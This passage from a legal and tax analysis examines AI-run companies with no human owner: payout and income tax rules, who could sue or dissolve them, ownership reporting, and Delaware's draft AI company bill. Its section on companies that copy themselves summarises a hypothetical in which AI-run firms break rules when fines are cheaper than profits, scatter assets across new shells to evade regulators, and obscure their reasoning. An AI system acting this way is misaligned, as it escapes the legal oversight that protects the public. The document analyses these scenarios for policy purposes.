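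These examples are much weaker evidence of how a judge would treat an ownerless entity run by an AI. Investors accept orphan companies and purpose trusts partly because human directors and trustees answer for them, so their success does not show that a court would accept a version without those people. The question has not come up with the AI-run shops. If Andon Market stopped paying its rent, the landlord could pursue the people or company on the lease, and a court would not need to decide whether Luna owns the shop, as claimed on Luna's website.

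## Would charity payout rules apply?

In the United States, a private foundation must spend about 5% of its investments on charity each year or pay a heavy tax. The storage service would have the same duty only if it met one of two definitions in the federal tax code. No published ruling appears to apply either definition to an ownerless vehicle that follows software's instructions, so a tax lawyer would have to work from the code and the regulations.

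### How the payout rule works

Congress passed the payout rule in 1969. Until then, a donor could immediately deduct a large gift to a family foundation, while the foundation kept the money for decades and gave charities very little.

The calculation starts from the assets that a foundation holds as investments, such as shares and bonds, but not a museum's building or paintings. According to the accounting firm PKF O'Connor Davies, the foundation must distribute at least 5% of those assets' value in the previous year. Grants to other charities count towards this, as do reasonable administrative expenses and program-related investments, such as a cheap loan to a housing charity. The IRS's *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income* explains that the foundation can subtract the tax on its investment income from the amount it must distribute. That tax is 1.39% under the U.S. Code's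 *Excise tax based on investment income*.

A foundation with $100 million in investments that earn 7% a year pays $97,300 in tax on its $7 million of income and must distribute about $4.9 million. If it distributes only $3 million by the end of the following year, it owes a 30% tax on the missing $1.9 million, or about $570,000, under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. It must still distribute the missing money after paying this tax. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a further 100% tax follows if the foundation does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of a notice from the IRS. A foundation can set money aside for certain major projects, such as a new building, but for no more than 60 months.

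### The two triggers

Charity payout rules usually apply to an organisation because it is a private foundation. Only organisations that qualify as charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can be private foundations. According to IRS training material, a charity is a private foundation unless it falls into an excluded category, such as churches, schools and charities with broad public support.

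The other trigger applies to trusts that never obtained charitable status. Section 4947 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Application of taxes to certain nonexempt trusts*, extends the foundation rules to such a trust if all its remaining interests serve charitable purposes and someone has taken a tax deduction for them. The founder might have taken the deduction against income, gift or estate tax, or the trust might have taken it for income it gives to charity.

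These conditions leave gaps. If a founder created a trust for a public digital archive, and neither the founder nor the trust claimed a deduction, the trust would stay outside the rule. Once someone has taken a deduction, a trust that serves charity only in part falls under several of the foundation rules, including the taxes on self-dealing and risky investments, but not the payout rule (section 4942).

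### Four versions of the running example

The zero-member LLC sells file storage and keeps the profit. It has no charitable purpose and has never applied for charitable status, so it is not a private foundation. Section 4947 does not apply because the LLC is not a trust. These rules would not require it to distribute any of its money, whether it held $1 million or $1 billion.

Charity payout rules also would not apply to two companies that own each other. Neither company is a charity or a trust, and passing the surplus between them does not create a duty to pay it to anyone else.

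The non-charitable purpose trust comes closer, because it is a trust with a purpose. But keeping a commercial storage service running is not a charitable purpose, and the founder could not properly deduct the gift. A court might release surplus funds under some states' trust laws, but only if somebody asked it to. The Chouinard family, which owned Patagonia, also received no charitable deduction for the voting shares they gave to a purpose trust, and paid about $17.5 million in tax on the gift. The payout rule does not cover the Holdfast Collective either, because its tax status, which lets it spend on politics, is different from a charity's.

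The payout rule applies only to the memberless nonprofit version. Suppose the founder chooses the digital archive, which suits charitable status better than a storage business does. The founder puts $100 million into a nonprofit corporation without members and deducts the gift. The nonprofit is a private foundation by default and must distribute about $4.9 million a year. It must also follow the other foundation rules, including a limit on how much of a business a foundation can own, so it could not easily hold the whole storage company as an investment.

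| Version | Private foundation? | Charitable trust with a deduction? | Annual payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-member LLC | No | No | None |
| Cross-owned LLCs | No | No | None |
| Non-charitable purpose trust | No | No | None |
| Memberless nonprofit that claims charitable status | Yes, by default | No, it is a corporation | About 5%, unless it qualifies as a public charity or an operating foundation |

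Whether payout rules apply depends on the tax treatment the founder asked for, not on who controls the money. A foundation with careful human trustees must pay out every year, while a memberless company that follows a program can keep everything it has left after tax.

### How the nonprofit could still avoid the payout

A charity escapes the payout rule if enough of its support comes from the public. The IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements* describes two ways to show this, both measured over five years. Under the first, at least a third of the charity's support must come from public donations, or at least 10% if other facts show that it depends on the public. Under the second, donations and fees for its charitable work must together make up more than a third of its support. The IRS's *EO operational requirements* adds that no more than a third can come from investment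 income.

For an archive that charges libraries for access, the cap on investment income is the harder part to meet. If its $100 million fund earns $7 million a year in interest and dividends, it needs at least $21 million in total support, including $14 million from fees and donations. At the same yield, a $500 million fund would require $70 million from those sources. A charity that builds up a large fund therefore tends to become a private foundation. The IRS's *Determination Letter 201925019* (2019) reclassified a charity that had failed the public support test in several years and earned too much from its investments. The charity then owed tax on its investment income for two years and on money it had not distributed.

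But the tests compare a charity's sources of income and do not measure the size of its fund. Gains on shares that a charity has not sold do not count as income, so a nonprofit could hold billions of dollars in shares that pay no dividends and pass the tests with modest donations or fees.

The OpenAI Foundation shows how rich a charity can be without a payout duty. Despite its name, it is a public charity, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Most of the $130 billion was a 26% stake in OpenAI's business. A private foundation of that size would have to distribute roughly $6.5 billion a year. As of January 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had recently announced $40.5 million in grants and had pledged $25 billion without a timetable. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, by the legal scholar Ellen Aprill,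 explains how it kept its public charity status after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2024, the annual return that charities file, reported revenue of only $691,271, of which $4,433 came from contributions.

The archive could instead remain a private foundation and qualify as an operating foundation, which does its own charitable work and makes few grants. According to the IRS, it must spend directly on that work at least 85% of its adjusted net income or of its minimum investment return (the 5% figure), whichever is lower. It must also pass a test based on its assets, endowment or support. The IRS's *Request for private operating foundation classification under IRC 4942(j)(3)* gives the example of a museum that was endowed by a single donor and spends 90% of its income on its own operations.

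A digital archive run by software fits this description well. On a $100 million fund, 85% of the minimum return is $4.25 million, so the archive would still have to spend about that much each year. But it could spend the money on its own servers, programmers and electricity, and would never have to give any to another organisation. This is probably the best form of charitable status for a founder who wants the system to keep control of its resources. The IRS could object if the spending did more to enlarge the system than to preserve records.

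### The tax status of a company with no owner

The other three versions have no payout duty, so income tax is the main legal limit on how fast they can grow. The rate depends on what kind of taxpayer each one is, and American tax law has no special category for LLCs.

The Treasury regulation *Business entities; definitions* sorts businesses by how many owners they have. A business with two or more owners is either a corporation or a partnership. A business with one owner is either a corporation or a "disregarded" entity, which means the owner reports its income as if the company did not exist. The regulation does not mention businesses with no owner.

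The founder can deal with this gap in advance. The federal regulation *Classification of certain business entities* (eCFR) lets an LLC choose to be taxed as a corporation by filing a form, and a later change in the number of members does not affect that choice. The founder could sign the form as sole member and then leave, and the storage company would continue to pay the 21% federal corporate tax rate.

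Without the form, the LLC is a disregarded entity until the founder leaves, and then it has no owner to report its income. The IRS probably wouldn't accept that nobody owes the tax. It could argue that the company had become a corporation by default. If the founder had kept the right to distributions, it could also argue that the founder still owned the company for tax purposes. A founder who follows Bayern's four steps but forgets to cancel the economic interest might therefore owe tax every year on money that the program never releases.

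If companies A and B are each other's sole owners, both are disregarded entities by default. A's income is then treated as B's and B's as A's, so neither company's income has a taxpayer. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2004-77* (2004) addressed a simpler case, treating an LLC's two members as a single owner because one was a disregarded company belonging to the other. The same method would leave A and B with no owner at all. The founder could again avoid the question by choosing corporate status for both companies before leaving.

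### The tax on retained profits

Congress already taxes some companies for keeping too much of their profit. The Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of accumulated earnings tax* sets the rate at 20% of accumulated taxable income, on top of ordinary company tax. Congress aimed the tax at shareholders, to discourage rich owners from leaving profits in a company to avoid personal tax on dividends. It therefore fits a storage service with a growing bank balance less well than it first appears.

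The Internal Revenue Code applies the tax to a corporation formed or used "for the purpose of avoiding the income tax with respect to its shareholders", and a company with no shareholders has no such tax to avoid.

Another part of the same section applies the tax "without regard to the number of shareholders". This probably means that the tax covers companies with thousands of shareholders as well as family businesses, and the online guide *Corporate Accumulation Penalty Taxes* describes it as reaching public companies. The IRS could argue that the phrase also covers companies with no shareholders. That argument is probably wrong, and even if it succeeded, the tax would still require a purpose of avoiding shareholders' tax.

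Whether a company has that purpose is a subjective question that depends on all the facts, according to The Tax Adviser, a magazine for accountants. An unreasonable accumulation of profit is one sign of that purpose, so an ordinary company with $10 million in the bank and no plans for the money might have trouble. The storage company could answer that nobody would have received a dividend anyway. That answer would be much less convincing if the founder, or a daughter who had inherited the economic interest, still had a right to distributions.

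If companies A and B own each other, each does have a shareholder. But the tax code lets a corporation deduct most or all of the dividends it receives from a company it owns, so A would save B very little tax by keeping its profit. It would therefore be hard to prove that A kept the profit to avoid tax.

The penalty is a more realistic threat when a purpose trust owns an LLC that has chosen corporate status. The trust would pay tax on any dividends, but it avoids that tax for as long as the LLC keeps the money. The LLC could still justify keeping money it reasonably needed for its business, such as to build a new data centre.

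A similar penalty tax on personal holding companies applies only when five or fewer individuals own more than half of the stock. No individual owns any of the storage company, so the tax would not apply to it.

### How purpose trusts pay tax

A purpose trust that is valid under Delaware law may not be a trust for federal tax purposes. The eCFR's *Trusts* describes a trust as an arrangement in which trustees protect or conserve property for beneficiaries, and a purpose trust has none. The Tax Adviser reports that one court listed "designated beneficiaries" among a trust's four required elements.

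A purpose trust is also not clearly a corporation. In *Bedell v. Commissioner* (1986), the U.S. Tax Court held that a trust created by a will could not be a corporation for tax purposes because it had no "associates", meaning people who join together to run a business for profit. A purpose trust may have none either. But the current classification rules date from 1997, so *Bedell* carries less weight than it once did.

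Whether the trust is taxed as a company could depend on what the trustee does with the property. Under the regulations, a trust that is really a vehicle for a profit-making business can count as a business entity. In 1935 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld taxing a trust like a company under rules aimed at trustees who ran a business much as directors do. A trustee who ran the storage service directly might pay tax at the company rate, while a trustee who only invested $100 million would probably pay at the rates for trusts.

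A trust reaches the top federal income tax rate of 37% at about $16,000 of income, and a 3.8% tax on investment income brings the total to 40.8%, almost twice the company rate. A trust with no beneficiary would still owe tax, because the Internal Revenue Code's *Imposition of tax* applies to the income of "any kind of property held in trust", including income that the trust accumulates.

The AICPA, the main professional body for American accountants, asked the IRS to settle how purpose trusts should be taxed (AICPA 2024). It proposed that a purpose trust should normally count as an ordinary trust but be able to choose corporate taxation. An investment trust with no beneficiaries would have an obvious reason to make that choice. Ordinary trusts can deduct income they pay to beneficiaries, but the AICPA recommended that purpose trusts get no such deduction for spending on their purpose. A purpose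 trust would therefore have less tax incentive to spend its income than a family trust has to distribute it.

A founder who keeps certain powers or interests in a trust can be the one who pays its tax, according to Aprio (2026), a guide from an accounting firm. A founder with a right to recover surplus funds might be in this position. The founder would then pay the tax from other savings, so the trust's money would grow untaxed during the founder's lifetime.

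### Thirty years of growth

Suppose a foundation, a company and a purpose trust each start with $100 million and earn 7% a year for 30 years. The foundation pays the 1.39% excise tax on its income and gives away 5% of its opening balance each year. The company pays tax at 21% and the trust at 40.8%, and neither distributes anything. Their yearly growth rates are:

- Foundation: 7% × (1 − 0.0139) − 5% = 1.90%
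- Company: 7% × (1 − 0.21) = 5.53%
- Trust: 7% × (1 − 0.408) = 4.14%

The final balance is $100 million × (1 + growth rate)^30.

| Vehicle | Balance after 30 years | Total tax | Total given to charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | $176 million | $4 million | $200 million |
| Ownerless company | $503 million | $107 million | None |
| Purpose trust | $338 million | $164 million | None |

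Income tax slows the ownerless company's growth, but the company still ends up with almost three times as much as the foundation. If prices rose by 2.5% a year, the foundation would shrink in real terms, with its $176 million worth $84 million in today's money, while the company's $503 million would be worth $240 million. Even if the accumulated earnings tax took a further 20% of the company's after-tax profit every year, the company would reach about $366 million before adjusting for inflation.

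The table also shows how much money leaves each vehicle for public use. The foundation provides about $204 million in grants and tax, and the company about half as much. The trust pays $164 million in tax, about 80% of the foundation's total, but Congress decides how to spend that money, whereas the foundation chooses its own grants.

The calculation assumes steady returns and leaves out state taxes, running costs and any tax on the original gift. Its most important assumption is that all income is taxable in the year it arises. Shares that pay no dividends generally create no tax bill for their holder until they are sold, so a company that kept such shares could finish closer to $761 million, the total for a completely untaxed fund. A foundation can subtract the excise tax from its required payout, so one that paid only the legal minimum would end with $181 million and would have given away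 about $199 million.

### Should Congress extend the payout rule?

The best argument for extending the rule is that the savings of an ownerless vehicle, such as the storage company, would never pass through an estate. A human owner's fortune eventually passes to heirs, who may spend or divide it, and the estate may owe federal tax at rates of up to 40%. Over a century, a family fortune might pass through three or four estates.

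The present rule also gives founders a reason to avoid charitable status. The founder of the digital archive can set up a charity, which has to spend money every year and answer to public officials, or give up the deduction and use a purpose trust, which can keep its money. The purpose trust is more attractive to founders who want less human oversight.

The reaction to the OpenAI Foundation suggests that a very large fund with no payout duty would alarm people. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the case "deserves everyone's attention". But the critics rely partly on the principle that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public, as Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation explained. That principle would be hard to apply to the profits of a storage business that had paid its taxes.

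Opponents of extension can add that foundations must put money to charitable use in return for a public subsidy. Donors deduct their gifts, and foundations then pay 1.39% tax on investment income where a company pays 21%. Section 4947 likewise covers a charitable trust only if someone took a deduction. The AICPA would like to extend that section to charitable companies but keep the deduction condition. The ownerless company in the example received no such subsidy and paid $107 million in tax.

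If Congress added a 5% payout requirement to ordinary income tax, ownerless vehicles would face a much heavier burden than foundations do. On the same assumptions, and without a deduction for the payments, the company would end with $117 million and the trust with $77 million. Unlike a foundation, a storage company has no charitable purpose to determine who receives the money, so Congress would also have to choose one for it or take the money itself.

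A rule for companies with no owner would also be easy to avoid. The founder could give a friend the right to 0.1% of the profits, and the company would have an owner. Congress could require a larger human share, but founders would then have a reason to go just above whatever threshold it set.

The lack of a subsidy is a good reason not to copy the charity rule, but it does not weaken the argument about inheritance, because estate tax applies whether or not the dead person received a tax break. A periodic tax on ownerless wealth would address that argument more directly than a compulsory gift to charity. Britain already charges many trusts up to 6% of their value every ten years. Three charges at that rate would reduce the company's $503 million to about $418 million, whereas a single 40% estate tax would leave $302 million. Congress would therefore need a higher rate to have a similar effect.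 An American version might face a constitutional challenge, since the Constitution restricts federal taxes on property.

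## Who could take such a vehicle to court or close it?

In most American states the attorney general can investigate a charity, sue to recover money its managers misspent, and ask a court to replace them or close the organisation. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued the Donald J. Trump Foundation for spending charitable money on Trump's election campaign and business interests. The foundation agreed to dissolve under court supervision, and a judge later ordered Trump to pay $2 million.

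Private people can seldom sue because they lack standing, the right to bring a particular case. A foundation that had paid for scholarships at the University of Bridgeport sued the university, alleging that it had closed its nursing school and moved the scholarship money into its general funds. In 1997 Connecticut's highest court rejected the suit, holding that even a donor could not sue unless the terms of the gift reserved that right. The Uniform Trust Code now lets the founder of a charitable trust enforce it, but does not give the public that right.

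The IRS can withdraw a charity's tax exemption. It did so to Bob Jones University, which banned interracial dating, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1983. A charity also loses its exemption automatically if it fails to file its annual return three years in a row. An organisation that loses its exemption can carry on, but it pays tax. Outsiders generally cannot make the IRS act. In *Allen v. Wright* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the parents of Black schoolchildren had no standing to challenge how the IRS granted exemptions to private schools that they said were segregated.

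### Charitable purpose and tax exemption

The attorney general has special power over charities because they have a public purpose. The IRS can withdraw a tax exemption only from an organisation that has one.

Neither official has this kind of power over the zero-member storage company, because it has no charitable purpose and pays ordinary company tax. A purpose trust that keeps a commercial storage service running is in much the same position, and its enforcer does the job an attorney general does for a charity.

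The founder of the digital archive might give up the tax deduction to escape the payout rule, label the trust non-charitable, and still have created a charitable trust. Under trust law, a trust's purpose makes it charitable, whether or not anyone has claimed the deduction. Preserving records for the public is probably an educational purpose, and therefore charitable. The attorney general could then demand accounts from the trustee and sue if the money went to other purposes.

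Attorneys general also have some power over ordinary companies. Delaware's LLC statute lets the attorney general ask the Court of Chancery to cancel an LLC's certificate of formation for abuse or misuse of its powers or existence. The LLC doesn't need to have a charitable purpose, but the attorney general has to prove the abuse or misuse.

A 2022 ruling on the National Rifle Association suggests that getting a court to close such a vehicle could be difficult. New York's attorney general had asked a court to dissolve the gun rights group, a nonprofit, alleging that its executives had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit. The judge let other claims go ahead but dismissed the request for dissolution because the alleged harm fell mainly on the association, its members and its donors, not the public. A Delaware judge would not have to follow a New York decision about a nonprofit,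 but a storage service that kept its customers' files safe would seem a much weaker candidate for closure than the association.

With a few exceptions, such as family foundations, Swiss foundations have a public supervisor whether or not they are exempt from tax. The supervisor reviews annual accounts and must make sure that the foundation uses its assets for its purpose, a job that no American official has for an LLC. It can act without a complaint, although since 2024 creditors, beneficiaries and founders with a legitimate interest have had a statutory right to file one. If a foundation that ran the storage service had $10 million in the bank and no plans for it, the supervisor could ask how the money served the purpose.

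### Who is left

An ownerless vehicle has no member to complain about it, but several other people and officials have some power over it.

| Who | What they can do | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Customers, suppliers and injured people | Sue the company and collect from its assets | An injury, a broken contract or an unpaid bill |
| Someone with an economic interest, such as the founder's daughter | Perhaps ask a court to dissolve the company | The founder left without cancelling the interest |
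| The enforcer of a purpose trust | Sue the trustee | The trustee neglects the purpose |
| The registered agent | Pass on legal papers, or resign | Nothing |
| The state official who registers companies | End the company's registration | A missed fee or report, or no registered agent |
| The state attorney general | Ask a court to stop unlawful business or end the company | Fraud, abuse or another breach of the law |
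| A court | Dissolve the company | An application from someone with standing |
| The tax collector | Assess tax and seize assets | An unpaid bill, or a missing or wrong return |
| The state's unclaimed property office | Take custody of abandoned property | Usually years without activity on an account |

Creditors can protect their own claims but have little power over how the company is run. In *CML V v. Bax* (2011), a lender wanted to sue the managers of an insolvent jet charter company on the company's behalf. Delaware's Supreme Court refused because the LLC statute allows only members, and people to whom members have assigned their interests, to bring such suits. If the founder of the storage company had cancelled the economic interest before leaving, nobody would qualify to bring one.

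The daughter who inherited an uncancelled interest would have a better chance in court. In 2015 the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed an investor that held an economic interest in an LLC but was not a member to seek the company's dissolution. The statute mentions only members and managers, but the judge held that the court could also act under its general power to ensure fairness. That case involved a deadlock between two investors, so the daughter would still have to show why fairness required closing a company that was working as her parent intended.

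A registered agent mainly receives lawsuits on a company's behalf. LoPucki found that a Delaware corporation must give its agent the name of a human contact, but neither the agent nor the contact has to know who owns or controls the company. The contact can be a lawyer with authority to defend the company in court. A suspicious agent could resign, and the company would have to hire another to keep its registration.

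The official who registers companies has more power but rarely looks closely. LoPucki filed a 2016 annual report online for a Delaware corporation that had no directors. The statute requires such reports to name at least one director, but the website did not. Delaware accepted the payment and still listed the corporation as in good standing in August 2017. A Delaware LLC files no annual report. The state cancels its certificate if its flat yearly tax goes unpaid for three years, but software that can pay for servers can presumably pay that tax too.

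### When the state can take the property

States take custody of property that seems abandoned. A bank account typically qualifies after three to five years without activity, and the owner can reclaim the money later. The storage company's account would not qualify, because the company pays Amazon every month. The company also counts as the account's owner for this purpose.

The position could change if the company dissolved. An ordinary company that dissolves pays its debts and distributes what is left to its owners. In 1890, the Supreme Court considered what happens to property with no such owners, after Congress had dissolved the corporation of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The Court held that a charitable corporation's personal property did not pass to private owners when the corporation ended, and compared it to the property of someone who dies without heirs. The government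 could take the property and apply it to charitable uses. Congress later returned it to the church.

A state could argue that a memberless LLC is more like the church than a company with shareholders. The argument seems reasonable if nobody holds an economic interest, but the storage company is not a charity, and no court appears to have ruled on the question. English law is clearer. If the registrar strikes off a limited liability partnership with $1 million in the bank, the money passes to the Crown as *bona vacantia*, or ownerless goods. In both countries, the state can claim the assets only after the company has ended, so it cannot use that claim to close the company.

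### A solvent company that obeys the law

Suppose the storage company pays its suppliers, files its tax returns, keeps its promises to customers and has $1 million after ten years. Its creditors cannot force it into bankruptcy, because they can do that only to a debtor that is generally failing to pay its debts. The IRS collects its 21% and has no further claim. The registered agent and the state receive their fees. Getting richer is not a legal wrong, so none of them has grounds to act, even if the balance reaches $1 billion.

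A purpose trust is a little more exposed to lawsuits, because in some states a growing balance can give the founder's heirs a reason to sue for the surplus.

The LLC's weak point is that it has no member. An attorney general could argue that the company dissolved when its founder left and has no right to continue doing business, even if no customer was harmed. This argument would be most promising in Delaware and New York, whose statutes seem to require a replacement member, and least promising where the uniform act applies. It would not work against two LLCs that own each other, since each has a member.

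The attorney general would also have to be from the state where the company was formed. LoPucki cites decisions holding that only that state's courts can dissolve a corporation. California could stop a Delaware company from breaking California law but could not dissolve it. The company might also try to leave before Delaware acted, by selling its assets to a new company elsewhere, merging into one, or converting into a foreign company under statutes that allow this. Of the eight jurisdictions outside the United States that LoPucki examined, six let companies move both in and out by at least one method. Only China and Japan allowed none.

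Moving to another jurisdiction protects a company better against regulators than against creditors. A merged or converted company normally keeps its old debts, so a customer with a $50,000 judgment could still collect. But more lenient membership rules in the new jurisdiction might defeat a regulator's argument that the company should not exist.

### Ownership reports and bank checks

Before making that argument, an attorney general would have to discover that the company had no members. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, might have helped. It required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit. Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026) defines a beneficial owner as anyone who owns at least 25% of a business or has "substantial control" over it.

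The Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their beneficial owners through an interim rule in March 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, a final rule made the exemption permanent on 14 August 2026. FinCEN also said it would delete the information Americans had already supplied. Certain companies formed abroad must still report if they register to do business in an American state, but they need to name only their foreign owners. As a Delaware LLC, the storage company would not have to report.

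The law firm Butler Snow, in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, says the changes are "not necessarily" the end of the Act for American companies. Congress has not repealed it, so a later administration could try to restore the reporting requirement.

Even a full reporting rule would fit an ownerless company badly, because only a human being can be a beneficial owner. International standards from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, use the same principle. The definition still works for a nonprofit without members because, as LoPucki explains, directors who choose their own successors control it and so count as its beneficial owners. But a storage company run by a program, with no members or managers, would have no beneficial owner to name.

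LoPucki points out that a disclosure rule would force a company controlled by software either to admit this or to name a human falsely. Investigators could question that person, and they report that front men usually confess. The 2026 exemption therefore removed a rule that might have exposed ownerless companies, even though the rule could not have identified an owner.

When a company opens an account, an American bank still generally has to identify each person who owns at least 25% of it and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If a trust owns the company, the bank records the trustee as the owner, so an LLC held by a purpose trust can easily meet the ownership requirement. A memberless company can truthfully report that nobody owns 25%, but it still has to name someone who runs it. If it could not, a cautious bank would probably refuse the account.

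The founder can avoid this difficulty by opening the account while still a member. The bank would record the founder's name and might not learn that the founder had left until it next reviewed the account. By then the account would show regular income, modest monthly payments and no sign of crime. The bank could close the account, but it would have to return the money to the company.

Older experiments suggest that some gatekeepers were easy to get past. LoPucki describes a study in which a team led by the political scientist J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 company-formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation and an account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The bank accepted an uncertified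 scan of a driving licence that showed an old address. Both studies predate the current American rule on identifying companies' owners, so they are weak evidence of how banks behave now.

In *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), Andres Knobel of the campaign group Tax Justice Network discusses companies with no human behind them. He worries that an AI agent could pass remote checks with an invented name and a fabricated passport image, or buy a ready-made company. He argues that transparency alone would not deter such an agent from crime.

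Knobel would require each company to have at least one human who is liable for it, with that person's identity checked when the company is formed and whenever its ownership changes. He notes that this would also deal with companies that own each other. For the storage service, companies A and B would need at least one liable human, whom an attorney general could contact.

### Companies that copy themselves

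In a November 2026 paper, Hoel and Aguirre argue that the problem would be much worse if there were thousands of such companies. They call companies that AI runs without people "machine corporations", or M-corps. Markovic (2026) describes their main scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. A group of M-corps registers in the Marshall Islands, which already permits blockchain organisations, and does business in the United States or Europe. When regulators pursue one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies and creates new companies to hold them.

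Copying helps because each company is liable only for its own debts. If a single company holds all of a group's $10 million, a $1 million fine costs the group $1 million. If 100 companies hold $100,000 each, the one that broke the law can lose only $100,000 unless a court can make the others pay, and the software can go on running the other 99.

The paper also argues that an M-corp risks a fine or dissolution at worst, so breaking a rule pays whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A competitor with human managers has to consider the chance that one of them will go to prison. Prosecutors might also struggle to prove what an M-corp intended. According to Markovic, the evidence could lie in millions or billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning, and some developers are training models to reason in forms that are harder for people to read.

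This scenario is hypothetical, but existing law already offers some answers to it. Human fraudsters have long moved money between shell companies, so creditors can ask a court to reverse a transfer that left a company unable to pay its debts and brought it nothing of fair value in return. Creditors don't have to prove what the program intended. Judges also sometimes treat companies that share money and management as a single business, and 100 companies run by the same software might fit that description.

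Speed is a more serious difficulty. In an ordinary claim for damages, a federal court generally cannot freeze a defendant's money before judgment, and software could move the money several times in an afternoon. Regulators can often get a freeze earlier, but they have to find the money first. Needing bank accounts would slow the group down, because persuading a bank to accept a company takes much longer than registering one online. That constraint would matter less if the companies held cryptocurrency.

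Other scholars see the company as a way to bring AI under legal control. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* proposes an "A-corp" that AI systems would run but humans would own. Its founders would have to disclose the owners, and any change of ownership would go on a public record. The A-corp would hold the computing power its AI agents need in its own name, so a court could confiscate it. The longer article behind the proposal, *How to Count AIs* (2026), adds that the law can already hold a company responsible when nobody knows which employee did wrong, and could do the same when nobody knows which copy of a program did. But A-corps, unlike memberless companies, would have owners, and the proposal offers little protection against founders who choose an ordinary LLC.

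Victims may also be able to sue the people who built or used the software. A California law in force since January 2026 prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. If the storage service destroyed a customer's files, the founder could not use that defence. The customer would still have to prove the rest of the case, and the law would not help against a service that had harmed nobody.

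Hoel and Aguirre would require every company to have an identifiable person who actually controls it and answers for its conduct. Their other proposals include a register linking each AI agent to a human supervisor, and new FATF standards that could cut M-corps off from banks. They concede that they have not worked out how far a country could restrict companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the responsible human. Investigators could question a paid stand-in, but that person might know nothing about what the software was doing.

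## Bills that would create or forbid AI-run companies

Delaware officials have drafted a bill that would let an AI agent be the legal manager of a company. It would create a new kind of entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), and test it for 30 months. Other states have instead passed laws that deny AI legal personhood. Those laws barely hinder a founder who wants the storage service to have no human owner, and the Delaware draft is less of an obstacle than it first appears.

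### Delaware's draft bill

The plan began with House Joint Resolution 7 of Delaware's legislature. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) then set up a subcommittee to design a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a state exempts selected businesses from some of its rules. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the bill's principal drafter.

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is dated 2 June 2026. No legislator had introduced the bill by 19 November, according to Quinn. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects it to be introduced in 2027. It would need three-fifths of the votes in each chamber because it imposes a tax.

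The draft defines an AI agent as software that makes autonomous decisions "without routine human supervision or intervention". This software would manage the AIC, conduct its business and legally be its agent. For AICs, this would settle whether a computer program can be an agent, which Powell left open.

The draft also addresses the difficulty of proving what a program intended, by presuming that an AI agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person could have foreseen. If the storage service falsely told customers that it kept backups, they would not have to find a person who meant to deceive them. The presumption seems most useful in civil cases, since a prosecutor would probably still have to prove intent.

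During the trial, an AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty". The draft defines a counterparty as an entity, and its definition of "entity" excludes human beings. Read literally, this would let the storage service sell to companies but not to the public, and would exclude a shop such as Andon Market. This may be a drafting error, because the draft elsewhere applies consumer protection law to everyone who takes part.

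### One member, not necessarily human

An AIC must have exactly one member, and the operating agreement can't authorise a second. If an AIC loses its member without a successor in place, it dissolves at once. Unlike Delaware's LLC statute, the draft allows no time to find a replacement, and it forbids the operating agreement to change this rule.

The draft also prevents two AICs from owning each other, since an AIC may not be the member of another AIC.

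But the member can be a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, LLC or statutory trust (a business trust created by filing a certificate with the state). The general definition of a member also includes human beings, and supporters describe the member as "a person or an entity". Under the trial's stricter rules, only an entity may apply, and it must become the AIC's member. No human being could therefore own an AIC directly during the trial, and whether anyone owned it indirectly would depend on who owned that entity.

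The draft does not require that company or trust to have a human owner, but it does require a human "member representative", whom the member designates to act for it. The registered agent must have this person's name and contact details, and the representative must accept the authority of Delaware's courts in cases about the AIC. That gives a plaintiff somebody to contact, but the representative needs no stake in the business and does not become liable for its debts. Knobel's proposal would go considerably further by requiring a liable human in every company.

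### Could the member be ownerless?

It would be risky for the founder to make a memberless LLC the AIC's member, because Delaware law probably dissolves an LLC whose last member has left for good. Under the draft, an entity stops being the AIC's member when it dissolves. The AIC would then have no member and would dissolve too.

Cross-ownership would work better. If LLCs A and B own each other, each has a member and neither is an AIC. A could apply for the trial and become the AIC's member without breaking any rule in the text.

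The founder might not even need B. A could form an AIC, and the founder could then transfer the membership of A to the AIC, making each company the other's only member. The draft forbids an AIC to be a member of an AIC, but here the AIC is a member of A, an ordinary LLC, so the arrangement seems to avoid the ban. The AIC's stated purpose would have to cover owning A, and anyone could read it in the public filing.

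| Proposed member of the AIC | Does it fit the draft's wording? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A memberless LLC | Only while the LLC has not dissolved | If the LLC dissolves, so does the AIC |
| One of two LLCs that own each other | Apparently | The committee could refuse it |
| An LLC that the AIC itself owns | Apparently | The same, and the AIC's stated purpose must cover owning the LLC |
| A purpose trust | Probably not, unless it is also a statutory trust | An ordinary purpose trust is not on the list of permitted members |
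| An LLC that a purpose trust owns | Yes | The trustee may have a duty to step in |
| A nonprofit corporation without members | Yes | It has a human board and may have to follow charity rules |

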